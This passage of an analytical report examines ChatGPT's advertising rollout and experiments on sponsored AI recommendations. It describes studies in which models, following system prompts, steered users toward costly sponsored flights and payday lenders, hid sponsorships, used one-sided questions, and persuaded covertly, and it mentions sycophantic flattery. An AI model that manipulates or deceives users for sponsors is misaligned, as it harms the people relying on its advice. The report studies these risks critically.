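| Chooses the free plan without ads | No ads | Fewer messages and tools |
| Pays for Plus or Pro | No ads | A higher monthly bill |

### From one country to 89

OpenAI spent months preparing to sell ads. On December 2, 2025, it issued a "code red" directive that put its resources into improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land, an advertising news site. Gemini was gaining users quickly, so competition may have delayed the ads at first. That month there were also reports that OpenAI's models might favor sponsored content in their answers. When the company announced its ad plans in January, Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, wrote on X that ads would not influence what ChatGPT tells people.

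OpenAI gave the early dates in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) and the later ones in *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan* and *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Countries with ads |
|---|---|---|
| January 16 | OpenAI announced a test | None |
| February 9 | The test began | United States |
| March 26 | OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand | United States |
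| May | A self-service tool opened ad sales to smaller businesses | Not stated |
| August 11 | OpenAI announced launches in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea | Not stated |
| August 31 | Self-service sales began in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa | More than 40 |
| September 23 | Ads began reaching six Southeast Asian countries and Taiwan | More than 60 |
| October 21 | OpenAI added 26 countries | 89 |

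The October group included 14 Latin American countries, as well as Nigeria, Ukraine and Pakistan, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场，覆盖国家增至89个* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the new total at 83. But it also gave September's total as 63, and 63 plus 26 is 89.

Ad revenue also rose quickly. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a paper on sponsored recommendations, cites reports that ads were bringing in about $100 million a year within six weeks. By the end of August, OpenAI put the figure at $1 billion. Both are annualized rates, which scale revenue from a short recent period up to a full year, so OpenAI had not yet collected $1 billion from ads. News reports on the October expansion still used the August figure.

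The Information reported that the number of OpenAI's advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, but the two figures may not be comparable. OpenAI's October figure counts every advertiser that has ever run a campaign. If the August figure counted only active advertisers, the true growth was less than fivefold.

### Who sees the ads?

Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa studied the ads from outside OpenAI in *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026. They ran a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers operate simulated user accounts and record what a service shows them. Their 91 accounts represented people from neighborhoods with different incomes and racial makeups. They used 335 prompts to hold more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads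 reveal who is seeing them*.

The ads were clearly separate from the answers, as OpenAI had promised. Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to see ads, regardless of race. The researchers found no significant link between race and ads, but cautioned that their sample was too small to settle the question.

They measured the income effect as an odds ratio of 0.98 for each additional $1,000 of median household income. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Each extra $1,000 multiplies the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98, which sounds trivial, but the reductions compound. For two accounts $30,000 apart:

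0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.545

The richer account's odds are therefore about 45% lower. If the poorer account had a 3% chance of seeing an ad in a given conversation, the richer one would have a chance of about 1.7%. An odds ratio that rounds to 0.98 could be anywhere from 0.975 to 0.985, so over $30,000 the odds could be between 36% and 53% lower. The calculation also assumes that each $1,000 has the same effect at every income level.

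This result doesn't show that OpenAI set out to show more ads to poorer people. The audit recorded which ads appeared, but the researchers couldn't see the bids, the advertisers' instructions or the relevance scores. OpenAI lets advertisers target ads by location, so a discount chain that advertised only near its own stores could produce the same pattern. The simulated accounts' conversations may also have differed in ways that attracted different advertisers.

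An ad system can favor one group without anyone intending it. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran a gender-neutral ad for careers in science and technology. Fewer women than men saw it because other advertisers were paying more to reach young women. Researchers could find the cause of the income gap in ChatGPT only if OpenAI released its auction records, or if they bought ads with identical settings and saw who received them.

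### Why do counts of ads differ so much?

The audit found about 2.8 ads for every 100 conversations. Other researchers have found far more, including WIRED, whose test LLMBase summarized in *ChatGPT Ads Analysis* (2026), and the marketing company Evertune, in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*. The highest figure comes from data on American desktop users in Southern's *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (2026).

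| Source of the count | Date in 2026 | What it covered | Share with an ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | Published in August | More than 127,000 conversations | About 3% |
| Evertune | May 21 to June 8 | More than 401,000 prompts in 12 categories | About 12.5% |
| WIRED | March | 500 questions in new conversations | About 20% |
| SE Ranking | July 23 | 50,006 commercial prompts | 25.94% |
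| Data reported by Southern | Published in September | Conversations about video games | 47% |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of questions. SE Ranking used only commercial questions, which are the most attractive to advertisers. If one in ten of a person's questions were commercial and only those could carry ads, SE Ranking's 26% rate would mean ads on 2.6% of all questions, close to the audit's figure.

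Evertune counted replies, while the video-game figure is for whole conversations, which can contain several replies. If each reply independently had a 12.5% chance of carrying an ad, a conversation with five replies would have a 49% chance of containing at least one ad. The two figures could therefore reflect the same frequency of ads.

The numbers also changed as OpenAI expanded the program. In February, only some eligible users were in the test, an OpenAI spokesperson said in AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that the share of replies with ads rose significantly within about two weeks in July. Chance affects the numbers too, since the same question can bring up an ad in one session and none in the next.

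None of these figures measures how many ads a typical user sees in a week. To measure that, researchers would need to follow a representative group of users and include all their questions, from shopping to homework.

### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's January announcement, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), listed five principles for ads. Ads would support OpenAI's mission by making AI more accessible. Answers would stay independent of ads. OpenAI would keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell users' data to them. Users would control personalization and always have some way to avoid ads. Finally, OpenAI wrote that it does not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

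OpenAI's promise about time covers only one part of engagement. OpenAI earns more when it shows more ads, and it has more chances to show them when people ask more questions. A company could encourage people to return every day, or end each answer by offering to do something else, without setting a target for minutes spent. Nothing in OpenAI's announcements shows that it does this because of ads, but the promise's wording would allow it.

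Since January, OpenAI has strengthened its promise of a way to avoid ads, which now includes a free option as well as paid plans, but it has relaxed its rules on health. At launch it barred ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics." By October the help page referred to "personal health," and some health and financial companies could advertise. OpenAI had already changed its advertising rules four times between March and August, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026).

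SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of its healthcare questions, and nearly all of them were related to the question. Google's AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, had ads on only 2.64% of the same questions. These findings don't prove that OpenAI broke its rule, because the rule covers only "personal" health conversations, and a person comparing vitamin brands might not be having one. But many people who read the original promise would have expected no ads there.

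SE Ranking's result for news and politics, 28.76%, is less worrying than it looks. Many questions in that category were about newspaper subscriptions.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* says sensitive topics are hard to recognize among billions of personal questions. A request for easy dinners, for example, could come from someone who has just started cancer treatment and doesn't mention it.

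### What did OpenAI learn about trust?

On March 26, about six weeks into the test, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said few people dismissed the ads. It used these results to justify expanding to other countries.

OpenAI did not say what it had measured. It could have asked people whether they trusted ChatGPT, or inferred trust from how often they came back. It gave no sample size or margin of error, and did not say whether it had compared people who saw ads with similar people who didn't. Without that comparison, improvements to ChatGPT over those weeks could have hidden some loss of trust caused by the ads.

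The sample size matters because a small study can miss a real change. If OpenAI surveyed 1,000 people with ads and 1,000 without, and about 70% of each group trusted ChatGPT, the margin of error on the difference would be about four percentage points. A real drop of two or three points could then be reported as no impact. Among several hundred million users, a drop that size would mean millions fewer people trusting ChatGPT.

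Low dismissal rates are also ambiguous, since people may leave an ad alone because they find it useful or because they never look at it. Six weeks is a short time to judge trust, especially when many eligible users had seen hardly any ads.

In its August update, OpenAI reported more vaguely that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong," which could be true even if trust had fallen a little. The company could measure the effect of ads by keeping a random group of free users without them, on the same message limits as everyone else, and publishing the difference in trust and retention after a year.

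In the research firm Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83% of 409 people said they would keep using free assistants that introduced ads. This suggests that most people will tolerate ads, though they may trust the assistants less.

### What the other companies do

Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. Its February 2026 blog post, *Claude is a space to think*, objected to using personal conversations for advertising and argued that even ads kept apart from the answers would create pressure to make people use the product more. In its example, when someone mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads can simply explore the causes, while one that depends on ads also has a reason to try to sell something. Anthropic did not rule out changing the policy, but promised to explain its reasons if it did.

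The argument about incentives is sound, though the promise costs Anthropic relatively little.

Anthropic's promise also doesn't cover everything Claude reads. Assistants can use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024, and some tools return ads with their results. *Ads for Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 100,000 public tool servers and found that few carried ads. The operators had usually inserted these ads themselves, mostly as links that earn a commission. The assistant receives any "sponsored" label as ordinary text and can leave it out of its answer. A user could therefore get a paid link from an assistant whose developer sells no advertising, and OpenAI's labelled boxes don't solve this problem either.

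Google handles ads differently across its AI products. It put ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop in May 2025 and expanded them to eleven more countries by December. It also shows ads in AI Mode, where SE Ranking found them on 29.45% of commercial questions, slightly more often than in ChatGPT. Ads in Google's AI answers are concentrated in clothing and electronics, according to *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026).

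Google has kept ads out of the Gemini app but has not promised to do so permanently. In January 2026 it insisted that it had no current plans for them (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). That spring, Search Engine Land noted that Google had not ruled them out, and Quartz reported that the company had signaled they would come eventually. Google can wait and learn from OpenAI's experience, since anyone who dislikes ads in ChatGPT can try Gemini.

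Since December 2025, Meta has used what people say to its Meta AI assistant to select ads and posts on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. It promised not to use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, sexual orientation and politics this way. People who use the assistant can't opt out. Because an ad may appear hours later in a different app, they may find it harder to connect it with a conversation than if it appeared in a box under the assistant's answer.

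Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, began experimenting with ads in 2024, before OpenAI, but later pulled back in favor of subscriptions and sales to businesses. Its executives explained that ads could make users "start doubting everything," according to Quartz. Perplexity had labelled its ads too, so its executives evidently didn't think labels were enough to protect trust.

### Do ads pay for free access?

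OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it lets people use better AI without paying. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, said in Davos in January that the company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'*, 2026). Many ChatGPT users live in countries where even $8 a month is a lot of money. For them, an ad under an answer may be much better than a lower message limit.

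So far, ads have covered only a small part of the cost of serving free users. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, and about eleven in twelve of them didn't pay. Annual ad revenue of $1 billion is about $1 per free user. Computing costs were roughly $11 per weekly user in 2025, though not all of that went on free users. Ad revenue per user was low partly because most countries had no ads yet.

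Recon Analytics, a consulting firm, argues that ads won't solve the problem because heavy users cost the most to serve. They are also the free users most likely to subscribe, and ads may annoy them. Lighter users bring in little money. The firm underestimates one benefit to OpenAI, since annoyed users can also decide to pay for a plan without ads. But it identifies a weakness in the business. SE Ranking bought ads in ChatGPT and got 1,263 clicks but very few sign-ups, probably because the professionals it wanted to reach were already on paid plans.

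That gives OpenAI a reason to show ads to more people. A mature advertising business can earn far more per user: Meta's revenue is about $18 per daily user in a single quarter. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, warns that advertisers become a second customer, "the one with the real money," and that the developer then starts to serve them instead of users. That hasn't happened to OpenAI, which earns $1 per free user from ads and still makes far more from subscriptions and business customers, but the pressure to serve advertisers will increase if advertising becomes a larger share of its revenue.

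### Will the promises last?

Sam Altman told an audience at Harvard in May 2024 that he hated ads, found combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling," and regarded advertising as a "last resort." OpenAI announced ads 20 months later. Altman had changed his mind, but he had not promised to avoid them.

Google's founders also changed their minds about advertising. Before Google sold any ads, Sergey Brin and Larry Page wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards advertisers" (quoted in Marschall, 2026, *Ads in Chats*). Google later became the largest advertising business in the world.

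John Battelle, who has written about the search industry for decades, predicted in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) that ChatGPT's ad system would become far more sophisticated within a few years. He thought the first ads looked "harmless enough," but compared them with the simple ads that Google and Facebook started with. He noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users.

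OpenAI has since used that right several times. Within nine months it had extended ads to logged-out users, added conversion tracking and custom audiences, and tested ads during waiting time. In September it began testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers. Because these agents can hold a conversation, they are harder to distinguish from an assistant than a boxed ad with a picture is. Still, OpenAI has kept its ads labelled and its more expensive plans free of them, and none of the changes directly contradicts answer independence.

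Anthropic's promise not to put ads in Claude deserves the same doubt. The company withdrew its 2023 safety pledge when competition made it inconvenient, and it now has public shareholders who may want more revenue from Claude's free users. The promise is at least easy to check, because anyone can open Claude and see whether it shows ads.

Answer independence is much harder for users to verify. SE Ranking found that ChatGPT mentioned the advertiser's brand in only 4.44% of the answers that appeared above ads. That is reassuring, because a company that sold favorable mentions would probably produce more of them. But a lab could also favor an advertiser by leaving out a competitor or describing the advertiser's faults less harshly. To detect that, researchers would need to ask the same questions before and after a company started buying ads, then compare the changes in the answers with those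 for similar companies that never advertised.

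## Can payment change what an assistant recommends, and would users notice?

Payment can change what an AI model recommends, and in experiments most people didn't notice when it did. But the researchers ran these experiments on assistants they had set up themselves, so the results don't show that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has let advertisers influence its own assistant's answers.

A sponsored recommendation is advice to choose a product whose seller has paid for promotion. An ad beside the answer is the most visible way for a seller to pay to influence a shopper. A company can also instruct the model to favor a sponsor, train it to bring in revenue, or have it ask questions that lead the shopper toward the sponsor's product.

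| Route | What the user sees | Evidence from products | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad beside the answer | A labelled ad | In use in ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews | Putting sponsored items first had little effect |
| Instruction to favor a sponsor | Ordinary-looking advice | Not documented in the major assistants | Large effects on models and on shoppers |
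| Training on revenue | Ordinary-looking advice | Not documented | More sales and more deception, in simulations |
| Choice of questions | A helpful-looking question | Not documented | An effect on simulated shoppers, but only with a one-sided question |

The middle column relies largely on companies' own descriptions of their products, which would not disclose secret sales of favorable advice. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared the official descriptions of six AI products as of May 2026. They found no company that publicly described selling space inside the text of an answer, though some ads come close. Google can place ads within an AI Overview in some markets, and Copilot introduces its ads with a passage explaining how they relate to the conversation.

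SE Ranking's test of ChatGPT provides some outside evidence. The answers above ads rarely named the advertiser, and in 96.37% of cases they did not cite it as a source, according to Deda. This is consistent with answer independence but doesn't test it, since advertisers could have appeared even less often if they hadn't paid.

### An instruction to favor the sponsor

Companies that run chatbots usually give the model written instructions, called a system prompt, that users don't see. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, used one to create a conflict of interest. They told each model that it worked for a flight-booking site with sponsoring airlines, and encouraged it to prioritize those airlines. This was a suggestion, so a model could recommend another airline without disobeying. Each model then had to recommend one of two flights to a traveler, and the sponsored flight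 cost almost twice as much.

The researchers tested 23 models from seven families, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random each time, so a model's preference for a particular airline could not explain the results. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time.

Two further experiments tested other conflicts. In one, the traveler had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor, and the researchers checked whether the model brought up a sponsored flight anyway and whether it mentioned the sponsorship. In the other, a person in serious financial trouble asked for advice from a model whose system prompt encouraged it to promote payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans.

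| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship when it raised a sponsored flight | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | Over 60% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% | Over 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | Over 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

The payday loan results are the most troubling, because the system prompt told the models to promote the lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit. The models could have followed that instruction without ever mentioning a lender. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never mentioned one, which shows that a model can follow a commercial instruction in one case and reject it in another.

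No company's model did best on everything. Claude failed to mention the sponsorship more often than the other four models in the table. After solving a math problem, it also recommended a sponsored study service a quarter of the time, while GPT-5.1 never did. But GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored flight with 88% of travelers who had already chosen another airline, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time.

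Wu and colleagues call the missing disclosures "concealment." That may be too strong, since a model can leave something out without meaning to hide it, but the traveler is uninformed either way. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. The models favored sponsors through what they mentioned and how positively they described it.

Models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. Gemini 3 Pro made an especially sharp distinction, though the paper gives its rate for poorer customers as 27% in one place and 0% in another. To find out what drove the choices, the researchers told the models the customer's wealth and the site's commission, then fitted this equation:

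P(sponsored) = σ[α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) ÷ wealth + γ × commission]

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The coefficient α represents a model's starting tendency to recommend the sponsor, β its sensitivity to what the choice costs the customer, and γ its sensitivity to what the company earns. An extra $700 is 14% of a customer's wealth if they have $5,000, but 0.35% if they have $200,000. Most models responded to the customer's cost, but they responded weakly or inconsistently to the commission.

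So the models mostly followed a request to favor certain airlines, rather than working out how to maximize the site's profit. They also took into account what the customer could afford, but when customers couldn't afford either flight, the models still recommended the expensive one 31.5% of the time on average.

### Did the results hold up?

For *Just Ask for a Table*, Andreas Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments in May 2026 on twelve models. Ten were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were also in the original study. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the alternative cost $500 to $700.

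The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models 53%. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to richer customers, as in the original. The size of the commission again made little difference. Raising it from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate by no more than seven percentage points, whereas raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by at least 78 points.

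The claim that most models usually favor the sponsor held up less well. Only three of the twelve models did so more than half the time, compared with 18 of 23 in the original study. The difference could come from the choice of models tested, but the results also depend on which model classifies the replies. Maier's team used GPT-4o, which classified 47% of the open-weight models' 1,000 replies as favoring the sponsor. A smaller version of GPT-4o put the figure at 71% for the same replies.

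Mistakes in the grading software could change the results even more. In an early run, the grading model used up its word allowance on private reasoning before giving a verdict, so the sponsored rate was 4.7%. In another, the grader could see the tested model's private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the customer, so only 3% of replies seemed to leave out the sponsorship. With that fixed, the open-weight models left it out of 72% of replies on average.

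One of the replication's closest matches with the original study is doubtful, because the two studies seem to report α on different scales. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, α was 0.81 in the replication and 0.86 in the original. The replication's figure is a log-odds value, equivalent to a probability of 69%. The original figures look like probabilities, since they all lie between 0 and 1 and the value for Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning is 0. As a log-odds value, 0 would mean a 50% chance, but that model never recommended the sponsored flight to richer customers in the main test. If the original figures are probabilities, the two GPT-3.5 Turbo results are 17 percentage points apart.

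The same problem affects GPT-4o. It recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of the replication's trials, compared with an original rate of about 71%, which Maier's team calculated by treating α as log-odds. They suggest that OpenAI changed the model between the two studies. If the original values are probabilities, the original average is about 89% and the drop is even larger.

In the payday loan test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. But the researchers counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan," so a warning against such loans would have counted as promotion. They checked 30 random replies by hand and estimated the overcount at below 2%. Thirty replies are too few to establish that, since the error rate could be nearly 10% even if all 30 had been counted correctly. The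 true rates are probably still high, but perhaps slightly lower than reported.

### What can a user do?

*Just Ask for a Table* also tested whether customers could protect themselves by adding a short request to their question. The researchers tried four.

| What the customer added | Open-weight models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
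| Ignore any instruction to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The request for a table worked best, but the paper's title gives the table too much credit. The request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. The researchers didn't test a request for a table alone. The cheaper flight was clearly the better choice in this experiment because the schedules were comparable, but someone choosing a laptop or a health insurance plan can't simply ask for the cheapest.

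Still, asking for a neutral comparison is sensible because it shows the customer the price difference. It worked better than the company-side remedy the researchers tried, an instruction to GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, which lowered its sponsored rate from 45% to 26%. But a comparison helps only if the model includes the best options and the customer suspects that one is needed. A person desperate for money who asks for general advice is unlikely to request one.

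### Training on sales

A system prompt leaves a written record that an auditor could ask to see. Training is harder to inspect because it changes the model itself. Developers commonly train assistants by rewarding replies that people rate highly. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) describes a mechanism with a similar goal, except that it replaces people's ratings with the combined value of a reply to advertisers:

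maximize: average value to advertisers − τ × distance from the ordinary model

Lowering τ gives advertisers more influence and moves the replies further from what the model would have written anyway. Suppose an assistant would ordinarily recommend a certain hotel in 30% of its replies, and the hotel's owner values each recommendation at 1. With τ at 1, the best solution to this formula raises the hotel's share to 54%. With τ at 0.5, it rises to 76%. Any single reply could have come from the ordinary model, so a user who read one would have no reason for suspicion, and the change would show only in a count over many replies.

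In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how competitive pressure might change models by optimizing them to win over simulated audiences. In the sales experiment, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models had been told to stay truthful. The models were competing as sellers, so the result may not carry over to an assistant meant to advise buyers. But it suggests that rewarding sales could make a model less honest even if the lab didn't intend it.

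### Choosing the questions

An assistant can also favor a sponsor through the questions it asks before it recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones. The sponsored pair is much more comfortable, its rival is much better on another feature, and their batteries are equally good. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Most people would choose comfort, including many who care far more about the feature that the question leaves out. The assistant then recommends the sponsored pair, and the recommendation seems to follow from the customer's answer.

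In Li's experiment, one model asked a question, a simulated shopper answered it truthfully, and a second model recommended a product without knowing which was sponsored. When the questions were neutral, the second model chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%). When Li told the first model to ask about the sponsored product's strength but not the rival's, the figure rose to 70%. The shopper ended up worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

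A milder instruction, which mentioned that the platform benefited from one product but told the model to remain helpful, changed no choices. In the flight experiments, a mild instruction was often enough. The difference could be because the questioning model was newer or because it had a different task. Li's shoppers were computer programs with invented preferences, and all the product categories used nearly the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The experiment shows that this kind of influence is possible, but provides little evidence of how large it would be with real people.

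It also shows why checking the final answer may not be enough. Another AI model reviewed 20 of the conversations with one-sided questions and judged every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, even though the shopper ended up with a clearly worse product in five of those conversations.

### Would people notice?

An early experiment, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), found that a chatbot could shift people's preferences without their noticing. The largest test since then is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In two studies with predictions and methods registered in advance, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalog of 5,495 titles. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored."

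Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Participants named the books they thought were promoted, and the detection score in the table is the average share of those books that really were. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
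|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced 20%. The first two results are too close to tell apart, so talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The large increase came from telling the model to persuade. Only 22.3% of the people in that group reported any bias, though most of those who did could say which books the chatbot had pushed.

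The chatbots praised sponsored books more warmly and tied them to the reader's tastes, but they also talked down the alternatives by raising doubts about them or describing them in a few flat words. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of this talking down. The researchers didn't control which tactics the models used, so the talking down may not have caused those choices. The correlation still suggests that an auditor who looked only for excessive praise of advertisers would miss much of the effect.

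The labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Given the size of the groups, though, the true reduction could plausibly be anything from zero to about 12 points. The labelled group also took part a few weeks later than the unlabelled group, in the second study. Even a 12-point reduction would have left the chatbot far more persuasive than the search page.

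The researchers also checked whether people valued the books less when a chatbot had steered their choice. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead. The share who kept it ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across groups, with no significant difference, although the researchers had predicted that the chatbot would increase that share. They interpret the result as evidence of real conviction, reasoning that people who felt pushed into a choice would have been quick to give it up.

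The experiment found no loss in how much people valued their books, but that doesn't show that steering is harmless. About two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so most of them weren't very attached to their choice, however they had made it. The sponsored books were also picked at random from a catalog based on lists of readers' favorites, so people who ended up with one probably got a book about as good as any other. By contrast, a customer steered toward a flight at twice the price clearly loses money.

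After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including among people who had seen the labels. They may have read the word "Sponsored" without realizing that the chatbot was arguing for those books.

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, similarly found that people often overlooked advertising, in a smaller experiment with 179 participants. Their chatbot mentioned products whenever they were remotely relevant to a task, such as planning meals or writing a story. Some participants also saw a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of each reply that contained an ad. About half of them didn't notice the link, and only a handful clicked on it. More people tried asking the chatbot to stop showing ads.

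Many participants noticed the brands but didn't think of them as advertising. One said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions." People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, while those who saw the label trusted the chatbot less. This gives companies an incentive to disclose such ads less clearly, because users will think better of the product, at least until they find out.

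### Is "my pick" a paid recommendation?

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, September 2026) examined what real assistants say when people ask what to buy. The researchers took 117 product questions that people had typed into chatbots and put each one three times to the public versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, the developer versions of both, and Google Search, where an AI Overview sometimes appeared. This produced 1,536 answers, of which 700 came from the public products and named something to buy.

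| Among answers that named a product | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated a personal preference, such as "my pick" | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Called a product the best, overall or in its category | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Asked the user a clarifying question | 82% | 94% | 97% |

ChatGPT's style is more persuasive. A person who says "my pick" seems to have weighed the options and to stand behind the choice, and users may give the phrase similar weight when a chatbot uses it. But the researchers measured only wording. They didn't compare advertisers' products with those of companies that didn't advertise, so they couldn't tell whether money had influenced any choice. A model could say "my pick" about a product whose maker had never bought an ad, or favor a sponsor in a list with no first-person language.

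The comparison between products also gives little evidence that advertising explains the style. Google sells ads around AI Overviews but has kept them out of the Gemini app, yet the overviews stated a personal preference even less often than Gemini did. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI has made ChatGPT more conversational.

ChatGPT's recommendations were also unstable. When the researchers repeated a question, only about 18% of all the products named in the two answers appeared in both, equivalent to two lists of ten sharing about three products. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. An advertiser paying for a place would presumably want to appear more reliably. But a few products could have kept appearing despite the low average across questions, and payment could make a product more likely to appear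 without guaranteeing it a place.

A screenshot of ChatGPT recommending an advertiser's product also proves very little, because the same question might bring up a competitor an hour later.

### From the experiments to real assistants

The flight experiments don't measure how often ChatGPT favors advertisers. OpenAI says ChatGPT doesn't normally see its ads, whereas the researchers told the models in the experiments who the sponsors were and instructed them to favor those sponsors. The public and developer versions of an assistant can also behave differently. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to both versions of ChatGPT moments apart, the two answers shared only 12% of the websites they displayed as sources. The labs have also since replaced the models that Wu and colleagues tested, and the newer models may respond differently to the same instructions.

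The experiments show that users can't count on the model to protect them if a company decides to sell its advice. A few sentences in a system prompt were enough to change many models' recommendations. When Salvi and colleagues told five models to persuade, they found no significant differences among them, though with only about 80 participants per group for each model, they could have missed a gap of less than about 15 points. One of the five was Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted sponsors better than most in the flight test. Whether answers stay independent therefore depends mainly on what the company chooses to do, and it could change the instructions without any visible change to the product.

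The experiments also support OpenAI's decision to keep ads in a separate box. Listing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions, hardly affected what people chose, but persuasion in the chatbot's own words affected their choices a great deal. If OpenAI moved ads from the box into the answer, a "Sponsored" label would probably not offset the ads' greater influence.

The labs' promises cover their own assistants, but many other businesses build chatbots on the same models. A travel site that earns commission has the same motive as the imaginary site in the flight experiment, and it writes its own system prompt. Wu and colleagues argue that each company should have to show that its chatbot puts users first, whichever model it uses. That seems right, since the same model gave very different advice under different instructions.

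A lab could keep its promise of independent answers and still let sponsors influence the questions its assistant asks. In the headphone example, the answer was independent because the model that gave it had no information about who the sponsor was. The sponsor influenced only the question. ChatGPT already asks a clarifying question in most of its product recommendations, though nothing suggests that advertisers influence those questions. A promise that covered questions as well as answers would rule out such influence.

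## Does competing for engagement make assistants more flattering?

A lab can profit from changing what its assistant tells people even when no advertiser is involved. If people return more often to an assistant that agrees with them, the lab gains users, subscribers and chances to show ads. This can lead to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when that makes its answers less accurate or works against their interests.

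OpenAI released a markedly sycophantic version of ChatGPT in April 2025 because users had liked it in tests, so trying to please users can make an assistant more flattering. It is harder to say how much of the sycophancy in today's assistants comes from competition, since training on people's ratings could produce it even in a lab with no rivals.

### How approval turns into flattery

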